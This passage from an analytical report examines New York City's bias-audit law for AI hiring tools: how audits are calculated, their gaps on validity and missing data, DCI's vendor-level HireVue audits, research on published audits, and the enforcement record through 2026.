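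Even a useful tool predicts performance imperfectly. Suppose the call-center scores have a correlation of 0.30 with performance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. About 60% of the agents in the top half of the scores would be in the top half for performance, compared with 40% of those in the bottom half. The employer would do better than by choosing at random, but it would still turn away many good agents.

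Validation also raises a question of fairness that analysts can't answer with an impact ratio. If women score lower than men on the call-center test but perform just as well once hired, the test underestimates them. The case against the test is weaker if their job performance is lower by a corresponding amount. Timko and Schmidt listed fairness "from multiple perspectives" among the considerations that the guidelines require but the New York law does not mention.

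The audit also omits the third question, about alternatives. Under the guidelines, an employer must look for suitable alternatives as part of a validation study. According to the National Law Review, the Justice Department's 2026 opinion would instead require the worker to identify an alternative that serves the employer equally well, including on cost.

Because the bias audit does not test validity, a useless tool can get excellent results. Software that scored candidates at random would select all groups at about the same rate, and with enough candidates its impact ratios would be close to 1.0.

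In January 2023, while DCWP was still writing the rules, Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told the agency that audits should also examine whether tools work (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich*, 2023). She had helped test Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer personality from application materials. Crystal often produced different profiles when the researchers submitted the same resume as a PDF and as plain text. Humantic AI gave the same job seeker different profiles from a resume and from a LinkedIn page.

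Her team tested the vendors' own assumption that a person's result should not depend on irrelevant features of the input, rather than whether personality predicts success at work. This test is less demanding than validation, since a tool could give stable scores that have nothing to do with the job. But a tool can hardly be measuring a person's character if its assessment changes with the file format. An auditor could run such a test without data on job performance, which makes it easier to require every year.

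Full validation would be harder to mandate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, a researcher needs about 85 employees with both scores and performance records. Many employers don't have that many people in one job. A vendor could combine employers' data, but it would have to show that the jobs were similar enough for the evidence to apply across them.

Stoyanovich and DCI agree that a bias audit leaves out job-relatedness. She wanted the city to add it for the sake of job seekers, and thought that a clear notice of what a tool screens for might matter more than the audit. Timko and Schmidt advised employers to consider validity because other laws may require it and because it shows whether the tool is worth using. Stoyanovich also complained that commercial interests had dominated the discussion, including companies "wishing to conduct AEDT audits", a description that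 fits DCI.

### Who is qualified to audit

Timko and Schmidt argue for using industrial-organizational psychologists because they know the law and professional standards on employee selection and how to analyze adverse impact, including how to combine data and deal with small samples. An employer needs the legal and professional knowledge because passing a New York audit does not protect it under other laws.

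The pooling examples support the second part of this argument. Someone who only knows the city's formula would report 0.43 for jobs A and B without asking which jobs the men had applied for. But any well-trained statistician knows about Simpson's paradox. Psychologists have a stronger claim to expertise in validation, where they routinely decide what a test should measure and how to judge performance, but the New York audit doesn't include it.

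DCI's dismissal of machine-learning expertise is less convincing. Timko and Schmidt said such expertise had no meaningful relevance to New York audits and "limited relevance" to the wider legal frameworks on adverse impact. Yet Dunleavy's slides list explainability as one of the four pillars, and in 2016 he had warned about models that are hard to interpret or that change often. If a vendor retrains its model mid-year, the audit data may come from two different tools, and an auditor who knows how such systems work is more likely to ask about retraining. Stoyanovich's team included data scientists, an industrial-organizational psychologist, a sociologist and an investigative journalist.

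The people doing this work came from many fields. Of the 17 participants Groves and colleagues interviewed, seven had a background in data science and only one in occupational psychology, the British name for DCI's specialty. Others came from law, economics, ethics or software engineering. Several cited their own field as what qualified them, as DCI does. The researchers recruited through published audits, their own contacts and referrals, and some auditors declined, so these numbers don't measure how common each profession is in the market. The study also didn't compare audit quality by auditors' training, so it provides no evidence on whether DCI's psychologists do better work than data scientists.

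The interviewees also disagreed about independence. Two who helped companies prepare for audits refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor should not give advice. Others saw no conflict in offering both services, and one said that working closely with clients had improved the clients' data and the audit. Two interviewees pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate accounting, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

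On its service page, DCI Consulting promises to explain a client's results and "prioritize your next steps". New York's independence standard allows this, but it would be a problem under a stricter view of independence, because an auditor that hopes to sell further advice may have a reason to keep the client happy, whatever its professional background.

Groves and colleagues recommended official standards for algorithm auditors that would recognize several kinds of expertise. They also suggested a supervisory body like the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. Some of the errors they heard about could be caught without a specialist. For example, one client had no data on its candidates' gender, so it assumed that half were men and half were women because that is roughly the split in the US population.

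## 2024 to 2026: what published audits showed and how the law was enforced

Employers post their bias audits on their own websites, and DCWP does not appear to keep a public collection, so anyone comparing the results has to find the audits first. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report spending hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 employers and vendors. Some reports cover several tools or jobs, so the 44 contain 116 separate audits. DCI and Holistic AI each wrote 20% of the reports, more than any other auditor.

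Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has filed a federal complaint against a vendor of hiring tests, so it is a party to the debate. The team published its data and code, so others can check the counts.

The search found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. An earlier search by Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) found 13 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Wright's team warned against treating every missing audit as a violation, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool counts as an AEDT. A company that considers its software's scores a minor factor can conclude that the law does not apply and publish nothing. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell it apart from breaking the law.

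Some employers also erased earlier results by posting the new year's audit at the same web address as the old one. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but a follow-up from 2024 for only 13 of them. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool.

### What the 116 audits contained

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. All of these low ratios involved race or the intersectional categories, not sex alone. This is compatible with Wright's finding that 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.80, because a complete audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If 4% of ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about 60% of complete audits would have at least one.

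In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the statute requires employers to publish. In 62%, they could not tell which jobs the tool was for.

Sixteen percent of the reports relied on test data. Running invented resumes through a real tool can reveal something about the tool, but in one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the tool played no part in the result.

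### Bounds for missing data

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates each group could have had.

Suppose a tool selected 50 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, and another 50 applicants did not state their race. If those other 50 were all Black and the tool rejected every one, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 50 / 150, or 33%. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 100 / 150, or 67%. If the highest group's rate was 60%, the published impact ratio would be 0.83, but the true ratio could be from 0.56 to 1.11.

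With this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. If Black applicants were 20% of those who answered, then 10 of the 50 unknown applicants would be Black, and the ratio would lie between 0.76 and 0.91. Under this assumption, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.80.

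Both percentages include the worst case, in which the tool rejected every unknown member of the group, so neither is an estimate of how many tools disadvantage a group. The 70% figure also comes from counting the same unknown people as members of each group in turn, which can't be true for all the groups at once.

Auditors usually know how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, and they could use that number to narrow the range. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing it. If the tool selected 25 of the 50 unknown applicants in the example, the lowest possible selection rate for Black applicants rises from 33% to 40%, and the highest falls from 67% to 60%.

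### DCI's audits of HireVue tools

Gerchick and colleagues also found what they call silent duplicates, identical results that appear more than once without explanation. Some appeared in reports posted by different employers, including JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. Others appeared within one report, where a group had the same result at two different cut-offs. If the data came from a single employer, that would mean nobody in the group scored between the two cut-offs. All the duplicates were in audits by DCI, and all but one of those audits covered tools from HireVue, which sells video interviews and online assessments. The researchers could not identify the vendor in the other audit.

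They could not establish the cause of every duplicate, but shared data probably explain many of the duplicates across employers. In January 2023, HireVue announced that it had hired DCI to audit its algorithms, partly to support its customers (HireVue, 2023). DCI's reports are vendor-level audits that use data from multiple employers. The method section doesn't name the other employers or give the share of applicants who applied to the company posting the report, so a job seeker reading Pfizer's audit can't tell how much of the data comes from Pfizer's applicants.

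The duplicates also affect the study's own percentages, which may count some results more than once.

In the Pfizer report, DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), the first tool rates applicants for internships and graduate jobs on "adaptability" and places them in a top, middle or bottom tier. DCI counted the top two tiers as selected because Pfizer uses that cut-off. The table below shows the results by race and adds a last column calculated by dividing the published rates.

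| Group | Applicants | Selection rate | Published impact ratio | Rate divided by Hispanic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 963 | 0.69 | Comparison group | 1.00 |
| White | 3,683 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Black | 1,122 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Asian | 4,602 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Two or more races | 300 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0 | — | — | — |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 0 | — | — | — |

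The last two columns differ because DCI calculated a ratio for each employer's use of the tool and then averaged the ratios, rather than pooling the applicants. It used logarithms to average them, so that a ratio of 0.5 at one employer and 2.0 at another average to 1.0. It averaged the selection rates separately.

This method avoids the distortion that Timko and Schmidt warned about in 2024. Simple pooling gave misleading ratios for the invented jobs A to D, but DCI's method would give the right ones, 1.00 for A and B and 0.70 for C and D. An average can still hide opposite problems at different employers. If women had a ratio of 0.60 at one employer and 1.67 at another, the published figure would be 1.00.

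The method also explains most of the study's ratios above 1, which are impossible under the city's definition. Such ratios appeared in 54% of the audits, most of them DCI audits of HireVue tools. DCI needed the same comparison group for every employer, so it chose one with a high selection rate and enough applicants across the data. At some employers, another group had a higher selection rate, so its ratio exceeded 1.

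A later report, DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue for Adaptability* (2024), contains an extreme case. Sixteen men of two or more races had a selection rate of 0.50, against 0.79 for white women, the comparison group. Dividing the two gives 0.63, which looks like adverse impact against the men. The published ratio is 1.67, which means the men did better than the white women who applied to the same employers. If all 16 applied to one employer, white women there must have had a rate of about 0.30. DCI warns readers that they can't calculate the ratios from the rates, but few job seekers would guess that a group with a lower selection rate could have a ratio above 1. With only 16 men, neither their rate nor their ratio is reliable.

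The zeros in the Pfizer table may not mean that no Native Hawaiian or Native American candidates applied. DCI left a group out of an employer's results if it made up less than 2% of the sample, or if fewer than three of its members fell on either side of the cut-off. The city's rules allow only the 2% exclusion, and only when calculating the impact ratio. The sex table covers 11,152 people, including those of unknown sex, and the race table covers 10,860. Many of the 292 people missing from the race table probably belonged to groups that were too small at their employer to be included.

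DCI departed from the city's formula in ways that are mostly sound statistically but make the results harder to check. In a footnote in both reports, DCI states that some of the law's requirements are "not aligned to contemporary adverse impact analysis practices", and cites Dunleavy and Morris's handbook as its authority.

### A tool with good averages and bad results for some jobs

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested the danger of aggregation using data on real applicants. The data came from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores people on how they play a set of online games, and covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics had trained a model to identify people who played like the client's current employees.

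Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then analyzed each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of positions tested. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. Because these positions attracted many people, those with adverse impact against Black applicants received 26% of all applications from Black candidates, and those with adverse impact against Asian applicants received 15% of all applications from Asian candidates.

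The researchers compared each group with whichever group did best in that position, but this can't account for most of the 10.6% of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. The method exaggerates differences that are due to luck, which should affect Hispanic applicants about as much as Black applicants because the data contain similar numbers of each. Only 0.8% of positions had adverse impact against Hispanic applicants.

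The study compares its results with an earlier analysis by pymetrics rather than with the New York bias audit that the vendor commissioned. That audit, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), covers 2022 applications to employers with a presence in New York City. The ratios were 0.915 for Black and 0.917 for Asian applicants, close to the study's pooled figures, and the overall verdict was "PASS". The vendor ran the calculations, and BABL AI checked the method and the documents but stated that it had not certified the tool as free of bias. The report has no results by position, so it cannot show whether the 2022 applicants faced the same problem.

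The study therefore supports DCI's warning, but it also shows a limit of DCI's own method. Bommasani and colleagues give a second combined ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, which seems to be an average of the results by position. This is lower than the pooled ratio of 0.90, so averaging revealed more than pooling did. It is still above 0.80, however, and a reader who saw only that number would not learn that some positions had adverse impact.

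Those results do not prove illegal discrimination. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they could not judge whether the games predict success at work or whether a fairer alternative existed. They advise regulators to measure adverse impact for each position, which the city's guidance does not require. Auditors would also need a rule for positions with few applicants. The study excluded any position where fewer than 30 people had stated their race.

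### Enforcement by the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A month later, Timko and Schmidt described the review for DCI's clients in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

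The Comptroller's staff made test complaints through 311, the city's general information line. Most of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. So the very low number of real complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found almost nothing wrong. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. All 32 companies came from lists that the ACLU and researchers at Cornell had compiled of employers with published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none.

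DCI had probably done the audits for some of the 32 companies, because Gerchick and her colleagues built the ACLU's list and their collection includes several DCI audits. Timko and Schmidt don't discuss the interest this gives DCI, or say whether any of the 17 potential violations involved its work.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, closer review of bias audits, and more use of the city's technology office, which has the expertise DCWP lacks. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

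Timko and Schmidt concluded that enforcement could become more structured and consistent, which is plausible for employers that have already published an audit. The refusals matter more for employers that have not. A candidate who never receives a notice is unlikely to know that a tool scored them, and so has no reason to complain. Cunningham and Witt (2026) similarly write in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that non-compliance is often detectable only through structured reviews.

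DCWP has had a more active commissioner since early 2026, when Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has also increased the agency's budget and staff. Around the time of a City Council hearing on October 5, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools, although most of the initiatives it lists concern pricing, subscriptions and other consumer matters.

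No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by late 2026. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. The Comptroller found that enforcement actions had been "rare", which suggests that DCWP had taken a few. The Comptroller also found that DCWP had not checked whether the employers then fixed the problems.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While New York promised stricter enforcement, the federal government moved away from disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281 of 2025 called that liability into question, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the order's effect on employment law was still unclear. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion and the EEOC's move to rescind the Uniform Guidelines made the federal shift clearer.

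This weakens DCI's 2024 argument that employers should do a fuller analysis because other laws may require it, since employers now have less reason to fear that a federal agency will ask for one. Timko and Schmidt's post on the Comptroller's review came before the June opinion and deals only with the city's law.

Private lawsuits are a separate risk. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job seeker who says he was passed over for more than 100 positions is suing the vendor whose software screened his applications. The judge has allowed the vendor to be treated as an employer under federal discrimination law, according to *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026).

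States have also added requirements. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that discriminates against a protected group, even unintentionally. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires notices rather than bias audits, but lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. An employer that had tested its tool separately for each job would have more evidence to offer than one with only a pooled ratio from a New York audit.
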